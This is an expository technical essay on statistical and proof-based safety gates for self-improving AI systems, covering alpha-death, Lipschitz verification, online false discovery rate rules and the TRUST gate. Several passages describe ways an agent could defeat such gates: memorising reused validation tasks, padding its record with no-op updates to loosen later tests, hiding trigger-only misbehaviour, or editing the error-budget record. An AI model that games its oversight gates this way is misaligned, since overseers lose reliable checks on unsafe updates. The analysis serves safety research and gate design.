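A lifetime error budget makes the test stricter for each new version, so a gate may eventually reject nearly every good update. Scrivens (2026) shows in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that, under most spending schedules, a gate that relies on imperfect measurements cannot avoid this over an endless series of updates. Scrivens recommends using mathematical proof instead. The result is correct, but it assumes that the gate never gets better evidence about later updates than about earlier ones.

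### Two conditions for an endless series

Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts update $n$ if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty.$$

The first condition requires the expected number of false acceptances to stay finite even if every update is unsafe, which rules out a gate that tests every update at the 5% level. The second requires the expected number of correct acceptances to grow without limit, however slowly, if every update is safe, which rules out a gate that rejects everything.

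Scrivens proves that no gate can meet both conditions if $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The proof starts from whatever the gate measures about an update. For a measured value $x$, let $L(x)$ be the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more common $x$ is among safe updates than among unsafe ones. If the gate accepts every value in a set $A$, then

$$\delta_n = \int_A dP_-(x), \qquad t_n = \int_A L(x)\, dP_-(x),$$

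where $P_-$ is the distribution of $x$ among unsafe updates. If $L$ never exceeded 10, $t_n$ could be at most $10\,\delta_n$, and a finite total for $\delta_n$ would mean a finite total for $t_n$.

Often $L$ has no maximum, because a few extreme values are almost certain signs of safety. If such values are rare enough, a standard result called Hölder's inequality still gives

$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

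For example, if the measurements follow two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, $t_n$ is at most $2.72\,\delta_n^{2/3}$. With $\delta_n = c/n^2$, this bound shrinks like $n^{-4/3}$, so its sum over all $n$ is finite. If $\delta_n$ shrinks more slowly, the proof uses a $\beta$ closer to one so that $p\beta$ still exceeds one.

The total number of good updates accepted can be very small. Suppose a gate divides a 5% error budget across updates by testing the $k$-th at level $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, and uses the best possible test on these two distributions. If every update in an endless series were good, the gate would accept about 0.6 updates in total, on average. Tian and Ramdas had already proved that the expected number of acceptances is finite for normally distributed tests with power-law levels.

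The proof doesn't cover the levels $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. Their sum is finite, but they shrink so slowly that raising them to any power below one makes the sum infinite. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible test can then meet both conditions. Sengupta's schedule for self-editing agents has this form, so the impossibility result doesn't rule it out. To cover such schedules, Scrivens also calculates how many updates a gate can accept within a finite series.

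### A million updates

Suppose the gate will test $N$ updates and its false-acceptance rates may add up to $B$. Equal shares are best here, because each further increase in a test's level gains less than the one before. For two normal distributions $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the largest possible expected number of correct acceptances is

$$N \cdot \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right),$$

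where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million updates, a total budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each test runs at a level of one in a million. It accepts about 0.009% of good updates, so even if all million were good, the gate would accept about 87. With 10,000 updates the figure is 33, so a hundred times as many proposals yield less than three times as many acceptances. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof, which assumes that such a gate accepts half of all good updates.

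A budget of 1 is also large. If all the updates are bad, it allows one expected false acceptance, and the chance of at least one would be 63% if the tests are independent. With a total budget of 5%, the gate would accept only about 8 good updates in a million.

These numbers depend heavily on the separation between good and bad updates. If one noisy measurement separates them by one standard deviation, the average of 25 independent measurements separates them by five, because its noise is one-fifth as large.

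| Separation | Measurements per update | Good updates accepted, total budget 1 | Good updates accepted, total budget 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,900 | 440 |
| 3 | 9 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 226,000 | 92,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 597,000 | 372,000 |

At a separation of five, the gate accepts about 60% of good updates, more than Scrivens assumes for proof. A test for harmful answers can also pass most good versions if it uses enough prompts. If the limit on the harm rate is 1%, testing at a level of one in a million takes 1,375 prompts with no harmful answers, and a version with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes 25% of the time. With about 2,530 prompts and up to five harmful answers allowed, the same version passes 96% of the time. A million tests of this larger size would take about 2.5 billion prompts, which would be very demanding but is mathematically possible.

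Any fixed separation eventually becomes too small in an endless series. With a separation of five and the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, good updates pass less than half the time from the 418th version on. For good updates to keep passing, each test needs more evidence as the levels fall, though the amount grows only logarithmically with the number of versions.

### When more data helps

More data helps separate safe systems from unsafe ones if their measurements overlap because of sampling noise, but not if the gate measures the wrong thing. Suppose a gate accepts or rejects a robot's controller based on the average size of its weights. The gate can calculate this average exactly, so if safe and unsafe controllers often have the same average, repeating the measurement won't separate them any better.

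This was the situation in most of the tests in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026). The main system was a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Scrivens made random changes to its weights and tried eighteen ways of predicting whether the changed controller would hit an obstacle, fifteen of which used summaries of the weights, the weights themselves, or both. One network classified all its training examples correctly, but on new updates its false-acceptance rates summed to 52 and its true-acceptance rates to only 66. On three other simulated robots, the measured separations were between 0.059 and 0.091 standard deviations.

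Scrivens counts all eighteen as failures, but most of these classifiers kept a roughly constant false-acceptance rate, and any gate that does so violates the first condition, however good its measurements are. In an artificial test with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of good updates and 18.5% of bad ones, and Scrivens counts it as a failure too. If the same gate had spread a total error budget of 1 over the 500 updates, it could have accepted 95 good ones. With a separation of 5, it could have accepted about 491.

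Three other gates in the study ran the controllers instead of only inspecting their weights. With short trial runs, all three accepted unsafe updates. When Scrivens gave them the full simulation that defined safety, total false acceptances fell from 17 to 0 for one gate and from 54 to 0 for another, and both still accepted good updates. The third gate's total rose from 34 to 52. Scrivens objects that the two successful gates were effectively running the computationally demanding safety check each time. This objection is about how demanding the check is and doesn't show that testing can't work.

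Scrivens regards red-team evaluations as the closest practical equivalent of the gates in the theorem. But evaluators can usually improve how well a test separates good versions from bad ones by writing more prompts, whereas combining classifiers that all examine the same features improves it only up to a fixed limit. More prompts stop helping once the remaining errors come from a biased grader. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that no evaluator includes, its test results may look the same as a safe model's however many prompts the evaluators use.

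### Alpha-death

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit that covers every schedule with a finite total, including the slow ones. Suppose that the fresh evidence in each attempt can never favour an update by more than a factor $C$ over a reference case that the gate should reject. If the test levels add up to at most $\delta$, then

$$E[\text{number of acceptances}] \le C\delta.$$

The proof is the simple case described earlier, in which the likelihood ratio has a maximum.

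If a gate always uses 299 prompts and a 1% harm limit, the best possible result is 299 harmless answers. A perfect version always achieves this, and a version exactly at the limit does so 4.95% of the time, so $C$ is about 20. With a 5% error budget, the gate can accept at most about one good version on average over its entire life. With 1,375 prompts, $C$ is about a million and that maximum rises to about 50,000.

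A gate with a fixed number of prompts also reaches *alpha-death*, the point after which the levels are too strict for any version to pass. Under the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, a gate with 600 prompts must reject the fifth version and all later ones, even if they give no harmful answers. With 1,000 prompts, these forced rejections start at the 34th version, and with 2,000 at about the 5,180th.

Wu and colleagues state that a gate given more evidence may no longer meet the conditions of their result. They also warn that limiting only the sample size does not always limit the likelihood ratio. Their formula is also unsuitable for forecasting. For 512 observations that are each +1 or −1, their general bound on $C$ is $2^{512}$, which is more than the number of updates any system could ever try.

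A lifetime guarantee doesn't always require significance levels with a finite sum. A developer could test every version at the full 5% and stop updating forever once a version fails. A false release then requires the first unacceptable version to pass, which has a probability of at most 5%. Perfect versions would always pass, so the series could continue forever and its levels would add up to infinity. But with 299 prompts and true harm rates of 0.1%, the developer would release only about three versions on average before a false block ended the series.

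### Smaller gains need larger tests

The size of the improvements often matters more than the strictness of the levels. In Wu and colleagues' sample-size formula, the tenth attempt needs only about 60% more observations than the first, but reducing the true gain from 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies the required observations by 100. Once the easy improvements have been made, a system may therefore stall long before its error budget runs out.

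*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that edit their *harness* (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model). The paper proves that, in the worst case, the expected number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect score. For an agent that fails 20% of the time and has a gap of 0.001, this minimum is only 20 runs. But it applies to any testing procedure that limits false acceptances, and it grows tenfold whenever the gap shrinks tenfold.

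The acceptance rule can also block improvements unnecessarily. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks, and the rule permits its score on those tasks to change by five points on average. Cai and colleagues' first rule counts this whole allowance as a possible loss, which comes to 4.8 points overall. An update can gain at most four points, because only 4% of tasks remain unsolved, so the rule must reject even an update that loses nothing. Their second rule instead subtracts an upper estimate of the losses, so it can still approve such an update.

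The researchers also tested harness edits on data-science programming tasks. About a third of the 288 edits met their target in a separate audit, but the gate, which had only 48 validation tasks in each setting, approved just two. For one rejected edit, the estimated contribution from previously failed tasks was 14.6 points, above the required five, but the lower confidence bound was only 3.8. Further runs supported a contribution of at least 5.5 points on the audit tasks, so the gate probably blocked this edit wrongly because it had too little data. The one-third figure is less certain, because it relies on estimates from 56 audit tasks per setting and the target allowed large changes on tasks the agent already solved.

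### Proof instead of testing

Scrivens concludes that gates for self-improving systems "should be built on verification, not classification". The proposed verifier starts from a version already known to be safe and calculates how far the parameters can move before safety could fail, without ever running the new version.

For the simulated robot, the original controller stayed at least 0.326 units away from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Scrivens estimated that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ could shift the robot's path by at most $44.57d$. The number 44.57 is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the parameters. Any controller within

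$$r = \frac{0.326}{44.57} \approx 0.0073$$

of the original must then avoid the obstacles too. The gate accepts every update inside this radius and rejects all others. If the constant is correct, it makes no false acceptances in those scenarios, so it uses no error budget.

The robot gate accepted all 500 updates in Scrivens's experiment, but these updates were about thirty times smaller than the ones the main classifiers evaluated. For updates of the larger size, the verifier's acceptance rate was below one in a million. The theorem is also about how many updates are accepted, not how much they improve the system, and a system can make endless small changes inside the radius without getting far from where it started.

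To go further, the system must establish that a new version is safe and draw a new radius around it. Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot arm with obstacles. In a representative run, the safety margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten rounds, the radius shrank from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth round. This resembles alpha-death, with a shrinking radius in place of a shrinking test level. One of the five runs also had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, so the estimated constants were not always reliable. If each new starting version is checked on a sample of prompts, the errors from those checks also accumulate.

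Scrivens derived constants by mathematical proof for small controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. At the largest size, the estimated radius was more than 700 times the proven one.

### What the GPT-2 experiment verified

Scrivens also applied the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and allowed changes to 147,456 added parameters. The gate had to keep the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, below twice the value measured after fine-tuning. This limit would stop an update that made the model incoherent, but it could miss one that led the model to give dangerous advice in fluent text.

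All 50 random changes inside the radius met the perplexity limit, as did 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens reports that the gate accepts 35.2% of good updates. That figure is 50 of the 142 changes that met the limit, so it depends on how many changes the experiment placed inside and outside the radius. The changes were also random, not improvements. The 50 successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% inside the radius.

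The claim of zero false acceptances depends on a Lipschitz constant of 0.168, estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by a safety factor of five. With a margin of 16.3, this constant would allow a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The experiment therefore tested only a small part of the region that would be safe under this constant. All eight unsafe changes were more than 1.5 times the capped radius away. If any of them was within 97 units, the estimated constant was too low.

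The companion study tested the gate on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, over 200 steps of fine-tuning. The gate accepted 158 steps by distance alone and ran a safety test of ten adversarial prompts on the other 42, and the model passed every time. With a broader test of 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model did not count as safe. The gate accepted a similar share of steps by distance in both cases, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. But if the gate had made no false acceptances, the final model should have been safe.

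A proof can cover only a precisely defined property. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving an AI system safe within a model of the world moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) notes that if updates can be arbitrary programs that refer to the gate itself, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A gate that evaluates only a bounded score can make perfect decisions about that score, but true quality can fall while the score rises.

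Proof is more promising for the software around the model. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that exhaustively checks a simplified model of its software to verify that nothing can bypass the safety controls. Statistical gates need this kind of protection too, because a lifetime error budget cannot limit errors if an update can edit the record of how much the system has used.

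## Self-improving agents: limiting the share of bad updates

A lifetime error budget makes the tests stricter over time. Online false discovery rate control avoids this by limiting only the expected share of releases that are bad. This suits agents that edit their own prompts and tools many times, provided that a bad edit does little damage, but it is a poor guard against severe harm.

### Earning back error budget

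In 2008 the statisticians Foster and Stine proposed such a rule in *Alpha-Investing*. The developer starts with a small error budget, called *alpha-wealth*, and stakes part of it on each test. A stake of $\phi$ gives a test level of $\phi/(1+\phi)$, slightly less than the stake itself. If the version fails, the developer loses the stake. If it passes, the developer keeps the stake and gains a fixed reward $\alpha$. The wealth $W$ after test $t$ is therefore

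$$W_t = \begin{cases} W_{t-1} + \alpha & \text{if the version passed,}\\ W_{t-1} - \phi_t & \text{if it failed.}\end{cases}$$

The table is for a developer who starts with a wealth of 5%, earns 5% for each release, and always stakes half of the current wealth. The clean trials are for a 1% harm limit with no failures allowed.

| Version | Wealth before | Stake | Test level | Clean trials | Result | Wealth after |
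|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.44% | 370 | Released | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 4.76% | 303 | Held back | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.44% | 370 | Held back | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.23% | 438 | Released | 7.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 3.75% | 3.61% | 331 | Released | 12.5% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 5.88% | 282 | Held back | 6.25% |

The sixth version is tested at a level of 5.88%, above the 5% target. Under alpha-spending with halving, its level would be 0.08% and it would need 712 clean trials.

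In return, the developer accepts a weaker guarantee. The expected number of bad releases, divided by one more than the expected number of all releases, is at most 5%. Like the ratio policy for medical software, the guarantee limits a ratio of two expected values.

The wealth lasts only if versions pass often enough. With a reward of $\alpha$ for each pass, a stake of $\phi$ breaks even when the chance of passing is $\phi/(\alpha+\phi)$. If the reward is 5%, a stake of 1.25% breaks even when one version in five passes, and a stake of 5% when half do. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that wealth tends to grow if most candidates are good and the tests have high power, and tends to run out if most candidates are bad or the tests are too small. An agent that has already found its easy improvements is likely to be in the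 second situation, so alpha-investing can also end in alpha-death.

Later rules limit the false discovery rate itself. Ramdas and colleagues proposed LORD++, which spreads the reward from each release over the tests that follow. The first release brings a smaller reward than the others because the false discovery rate divides by the number of releases or by one, whichever is larger, so the first release doesn't increase the denominator. The newer rules SAFFRON and ADDIS save wealth by using none on tests with small p-values, and ADDIS also ignores tests with the largest p-values.

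Robertson and colleagues compared these rules on simulated series of 1,000 hypotheses with a 5% target. Alpha-spending found less than 20% of the hypotheses that should have been rejected, whatever their share in the series. LORD++ found many more unless such hypotheses were very rare. SAFFRON and ADDIS did better than LORD++ when they were common. Testing every hypothesis at 5% without correction kept the false discovery rate under 5% when at least about 30% of the hypotheses should have been rejected, but the rate reached 65% when only 1% should have been. The need for a correction therefore depends heavily on how good an agent's proposals are, which the developer may not know and which can change during a run.

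### Why e-values help with related versions

The proofs for LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS require independent p-values. The p-values for successive edits by one agent can easily be dependent, because the agent chooses each edit after seeing how the previous ones did, and the gate may test the edits on overlapping tasks.

Xu and Ramdas removed the condition in *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023). Their rule, e-LOND, releases version $t$ if its e-value $E_t$ is at least $1/\alpha_t$, where

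$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1).$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the number of earlier releases, and the shares $\gamma_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to one.

The proof is short. Suppose version $t$ is unacceptable but the gate releases it. If there are $R$ releases in the end, this mistake adds $1/R$ to the share of bad releases, and $R$ is at least $R_{t-1}+1$. A release also requires $\alpha_t E_t \ge 1$. The mistake therefore adds at most

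$$\frac{\alpha_t E_t}{R_{t-1}+1} = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,E_t.$$

The expected value of $E_t$ is at most 1 for an unacceptable version, so the expected addition is at most $\alpha\gamma_t$, and the expected additions sum to at most $\alpha$.

The number of earlier releases has cancelled out, so it doesn't matter how the earlier tests are related to this one. With p-values, that number doesn't cancel, and the relationship between tests can matter. A lucky set of prompts could lead to many early releases, which loosen the later test levels, and also lower the p-values of the later versions.

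Each e-value must still be valid on its own. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) describes reusing data for several hypotheses as the typical source of unknown dependence. E-LOND can handle such dependence if the versions were designed without looking at the data. But if an agent used the test tasks to design its next edit, the expected e-value of a bad edit can exceed 1, and E-LOND's proof no longer holds.

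### How TRUST decides on an update

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies this approach to agents that edit their own harness while the language model stays fixed. In each round, the agent proposes one edit, and a gate called TRUST compares the edited harness with the current one on up to 40 tasks.

An update is unacceptable if it lowers the agent's true average score by at least a margin $\varepsilon$, which is ten percentage points in the main experiments. The *false evolution rate* is the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptable, where the share counts as zero if the agent accepts none. TRUST keeps this rate at or below a chosen budget $q$.

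**The test.** For each task, the gate subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's and rescales the difference to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, so that a tie gives 0.5. A candidate exactly at the ten-point margin has an average $Y$ of 0.45. The e-value starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by

$$1 + \eta\,\frac{Y - 0.45}{0.45},$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the money that a bettor would risk on that task. Gao and colleagues run four such bets side by side, with fractions from 0.10 to 0.75, and average the results. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the average reaches $1/\alpha_t$. At a level of 1%, nine tasks in a row on which the candidate gets full marks and the incumbent gets none would be enough. If the average hasn't reached the threshold after 40 tasks, the incumbent stays. Early stopping saved no tasks in the experiments, because the researchers still ran all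 40 to give the agent feedback.

**The allocation.** TRUST adapts its allocation rule from *e-GAI* (2025), by Zhang, Wei and colleagues. Let $B_t$ be the budget left before round $t$ and $\rho_t$ the fraction of it that the gate spends in that round. The test level is

$$\alpha_t = \rho_t\,B_t\,(R_{t-1}+1),$$

up to a fixed cap, and the gate deducts $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$ from the budget.

By default, $\rho_t$ is one divided by the number of rounds left. With $q$ = 0.30 and 30 rounds, the gate allocates 1/30 of 0.30 to the first round, which is 0.01, and 1/29 of the remaining 0.29 to the second, which is again 0.01. Every later round also gets 0.01. The test level in each round is 0.01 × (1 + the number of updates accepted so far), whereas Bonferroni would divide the same 0.30 into thirty constant levels of 0.01.

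| Updates accepted so far | TRUST's test level | E-value needed | Bonferroni's test level | E-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 | 1% | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 19 | 20% | 5 | 1% | 100 |

TRUST is never stricter than Bonferroni here unless a cap applies, but it has no advantage before the agent accepts its first update. Their 30% limits also apply to different quantities. Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting any unacceptable update in the whole run to at most 30%, while TRUST allows up to 30% of the accepted updates to be unacceptable on average.

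A **language model** reads each proposal and the history of the run, then rates the proposal for safety, how well it is likely to generalise, and other qualities. A favourable rating raises $\rho_t$ and an unfavourable one lowers it. If the rating doubles the first round's share, the level for that round is 0.02, which leaves 0.28 for the other 29 rounds, or about 0.0097 each. A bad rating can waste budget but can't invalidate the guarantee, because the model uses only information from before the test and the deductions can never exceed the budget.

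Using a language model to suggest the allocation is sensible even though the model is unreliable, but the benefit is unproven. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.9% with the language model's allocation and 43.8% with the default, and each score had a standard error of more than one percentage point.

### Correcting for reused tasks

The experiments used a pool of only 200 validation tasks. Each round draws 40 of them and then returns them, so by the start of the fifth round the agent has had feedback on about 59% of the pool, and by the start of the eleventh, about 89%. An update may then do well because the agent has learned from those particular tasks.

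TRUST corrects for this by raising the boundary of 0.45. Before each draw, it calculates the probability that the next task has been used before, multiplies it by a constant $\beta$, and adds the result to the boundary. With the default $\beta$ of 0.01, the boundary rises to 0.46 if every remaining task is a repeat. This allows for scores that are two points too optimistic, so the guarantee holds if an update that truly loses ten points appears to lose at least eight on the reused tasks.

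Nobody knows whether two points is enough. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to estimate $\beta$ from data, and their stress test shows that the problem can be large. An agent proposed edits and validated them on the same 20 tasks, and a gate accepted any edit with a higher score. The validation score rose by as much as 24 points, but after ten rounds the score on separate test tasks was two points lower than at the start. The agent had stored validation questions and their answers in its memory. The main experiments used a pool ten times as large, which should reduce this effect, but using new tasks in every round would be safer than guessing $\beta$.

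### TRUST against other gates

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several Wikipedia articles; DROP, a reading comprehension test; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each combination for 30 rounds with five random seeds. They then measured every candidate on 300 separate test tasks.

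- The *greedy* gate accepts any candidate with a higher validation score.
- *PACE* tests each candidate separately at 5%, with no limit for the run as a whole.
- Two versions of Statistical Gödel Machines limit the chance of any false acceptance in the run. They differ in the formula for the confidence bound (Hoeffding or Bernstein).
- TRUST uses $q$ = 0.30 and a ten-point margin.

The table shows averages over the six combinations. An accepted update counts as inferior if it did not improve the test score at all, which is a stricter definition than TRUST's own.

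| Gate | Final gain, points | Accepted updates that were inferior | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop within a run, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

The greedy gate accepted half of the improving candidates but later lost part of the gains. In one programming run, an edit told the agent to stop once its program seemed to pass the first example. Four of the 40 validation scores rose, two fell and the rest stayed the same, so the greedy gate accepted the edit. On the test tasks, the average score dropped from 75% to 67%. Four rises against two falls are weak evidence of improvement, since if both versions were equally good, the edited one would still do at least that well in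 about a third of such comparisons.

TRUST had the highest average gain, but it beat the greedy gate in only four of the six combinations. Its 2.78% comes from two of the thirty runs, one in which half of the accepted updates were inferior and one in which a third were. With five seeds per combination, the difference between 2.78% and PACE's 1.11% means little, but the difference from 45.59% is too large to be chance.

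None of TRUST's runs lost more than about 1.4 points at any stage, so no accepted update came near the ten-point loss that counts as unacceptable. The measured false evolution rate was zero, against a permitted 30%. As with the medical software policies, the results were much better than the guarantee, and the experiments provide little evidence about runs that come close to the limit.

The starting conditions also favoured gates that accept a few large improvements, because the researchers planted obvious weaknesses in the initial harness. For HotpotQA, the harness included an instruction to answer every question with the first title the agent saw. Removing such an instruction produces a gain large enough for even a small test to detect, whereas a mature agent would mostly propose small changes.

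### Why the familywise gates refused almost everything

The Bernstein gate accepted no updates, and the Hoeffding gate accepted three across all its runs. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that limiting the chance of any error is too conservative in practice, but the error budget can't be the main reason these gates accepted so few updates. The familywise gates had a total budget of 50%, which gave them a level of 12.5% in the first round, while TRUST started at about 1%. The familywise gates' levels stayed above 1% until the thirteenth round.

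Two other differences matter more. The familywise gates had no margin, so a candidate had to prove it was better than the incumbent, not just that it wasn't much worse. TRUST also accepted nothing when its margin was set to zero. In addition, the familywise gates used confidence bounds that are very wide for 40 tasks. With the standard Hoeffding formula, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 32 points in the first round and by 52 points in the last. A fair comparison of the two kinds of error budget would use the same margin and e-value test for both, and the paper doesn't include one.

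*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows that a gate without a margin can work with 40 tasks. The gate uses only tasks that exactly one of the two versions solves. It multiplies its e-value by 1.5 when the candidate wins such a task and by 0.5 when it loses, and accepts the candidate when the e-value reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. But errors accumulate over the run. If thirty candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has a 5% chance of passing, the gate accepts 1.5 of them on average.

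ZayxShawn tested this gate on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, again with five seeds. When no real improvement was available, a greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points, while PACE accepted almost no changes. When one large improvement was hidden among useless edits, PACE accepted only that improvement.

ZayxShawn also tried a gate based on the false discovery rate and found it so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. The two settings differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those for TRUST. A rule that loosens its tests after each release can't help much when a run contains only one update worth releasing. TRUST also has a ten-point margin, which PACE lacks.

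### The margin matters more than the budget

Gao and colleagues varied TRUST's settings on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the budget is 0.30, the margin is ten points and $\beta$ is 0.01.

| Setting | Final gain, points | Accepted updates that were inferior | Largest drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Budget 0.10 | 6.8 | 0% | 0 |
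| Budget 0.50 | 11.3 | 18% | 1.1 |
| Margin 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Margin 5 points | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| Margin 15 points | 11.6 | 58% | 5.3 |
| No correction for reuse | 11.0 | 23% | 1.3 |
| $\beta$ = 0.03 | 7.1 | 0% | 0 |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the margin from ten to fifteen points increased the share of inferior updates from 10% to 58% without increasing the final gain. That exceeds the unchanged 30% budget but doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a loss of less than fifteen points no longer counts as an error. A developer could advertise a very low false evolution rate by choosing a large margin.

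The guarantee doesn't exclude bio-creep either, because each update is compared only with the incumbent. Three updates that each lose nine points would lower the score by 27 points while the false evolution rate stayed at zero, although nothing like this happened in the TRUST runs.

### What a limited share means for safety

All three benchmarks measure how well an agent does its tasks. To use TRUST as a safety gate, a developer would replace the score with a safety measure and the margin with a limit on harm. The mathematics would still work, but the guarantee would be hard to defend. With a budget of 30%, three in ten accepted updates may be unacceptable on average. A smaller budget helps, but the guarantee still limits only the share of bad updates, regardless of how much harm each one does. If one of 100 accepted updates gives users working instructions for a weapon, the share of bad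 updates is only 1%, but the 99 harmless updates don't make up for that harm.

An average over possible runs can also hide a few very bad ones. Robertson and colleagues describe rules that instead limit the *false discovery exceedance*, the probability that the share of bad releases ever exceeds a chosen threshold. These rules still count a catastrophic release the same as any other bad release.

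Earlier successes can lead a rule to permit a string of bad decisions, which Ramdas and colleagues call *piggybacking*. Suppose TRUST accepts twenty good updates in the first twenty rounds, and the agent's last ten proposals are all exactly at the unacceptable limit. The level for these proposals is at least 21%. If each has a 21% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 91%, compared with 10% under Bonferroni. Yet the share of bad updates over the whole run would be about 10% on average, well within the budget of 30%.

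Cook and colleagues simulated a similar change, in which 99% of the first 100 hypotheses should have been rejected but only 5% of the next 100. In one run, an alpha-investing rule made eight false rejections after the change. Their own rule avoided these errors by also using a prior estimate of how likely each hypothesis is to be true, but that estimate has to be good. For an AI agent, such a change might come when the easy improvements run out or when the agent starts to exploit weaknesses in its grader, and the gate should become stricter at those times.

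An agent or its developer can also cause piggybacking deliberately by submitting easy updates first. Under TRUST, even an update that changes nothing can pass. After ten accepted updates, the level is 11%, so the required e-value is about 9. On 40 fresh tasks, an update that changes nothing ties with the incumbent every time, which brings the e-value to 9.5. The gate then accepts the update and loosens the next test, unless a cap on the level prevents it. The agent can therefore pad its record with useless updates, as a device manufacturer could.

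### Forgetting old releases and weighting severe ones

Ramdas and colleagues propose two changes to the false discovery rate that partly address these objections. With *decaying memory*, each release counts for less as time passes. If its weight falls by 10% with every test, twenty releases in a row count as about 8.8, and that total falls to 3.1 after ten more tests without a release. In their simulation, the hypotheses changed from good to mostly bad after 1,000 tests, and recent false discoveries under LORD++ then rose sharply. A decay of 1% per test made the rise much smaller but reduced power somewhat.

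Decaying memory also gives bad releases less weight as they age. That is reasonable if each new version completely replaces the old one, as with a redesigned web page. But an agent that edits its own harness may carry a harmful instruction through many later updates, and the measure would gradually stop counting an error that still affects users.

Ramdas and colleagues also suggest that a developer who has nearly run out of wealth could stop testing for a while, investigate why, and then restart with a full budget. This lets a product team avoid permanent alpha-death, but waiting provides no new evidence that the next version is safe, so each restart of a safety gate increases the total risk.

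*Penalty weights* make some errors count more than others. Suppose nine routine updates each have a weight of 1 and an update with access to customers' bank accounts has a weight of 10. If only the bank-account update is bad, the weighted share of bad updates is 10/19, or 53%, rather than the unweighted 10%.

Ramdas and colleagues justify penalty weights by noting that some false discoveries in product experiments or drug trials have more lasting effects than others. But their rule favours rejecting the more important hypotheses because it multiplies the test level by the weight. Unless the developer lowers the base level to compensate, the most dangerous update faces the easiest test. A safe update with a high weight also adds ten times as much to the denominator, which leaves more room for later errors. For severe harms, a low fixed level for each update or a separate lifetime budget is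 simpler and gives a stronger guarantee. The proofs for both decaying memory and penalty weights also require independent p-values.

### Where a share is the right target

Limiting the share of bad releases makes the most sense when updates are frequent, easy to reverse and unlikely to do much harm. Most A/B tests of web pages fit this description. If a few of the resulting changes make a page slightly worse, the company loses some revenue until it replaces them. A rule strict enough to prevent every bad change would also block many useful ones.

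Many edits to an AI agent are easy to undo, such as a new rule for summarising documents or a different order of search results. A developer that keeps old versions and monitors performance can reverse a bad edit within days. Limiting only the share of bad updates is harder to justify if nobody would notice the damage, if later edits build on the bad one, or if the agent can take irreversible actions.

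An agent's developer can use both kinds of budget. The developer first tests each edit for quality under a rule such as TRUST, then separately tests those that pass for severe harm, using fresh prompts and a significance level drawn from a lifetime error budget. An edit that violates the severe-harm limit can be released only if the second test wrongly passes it, so the lifetime guarantee holds however lenient the quality test has become. Edits that fail the quality test use none of the lifetime budget, which leaves more for the edits the developer wants to release.

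## AI data analysts: many test scenarios and an unlimited series of versions

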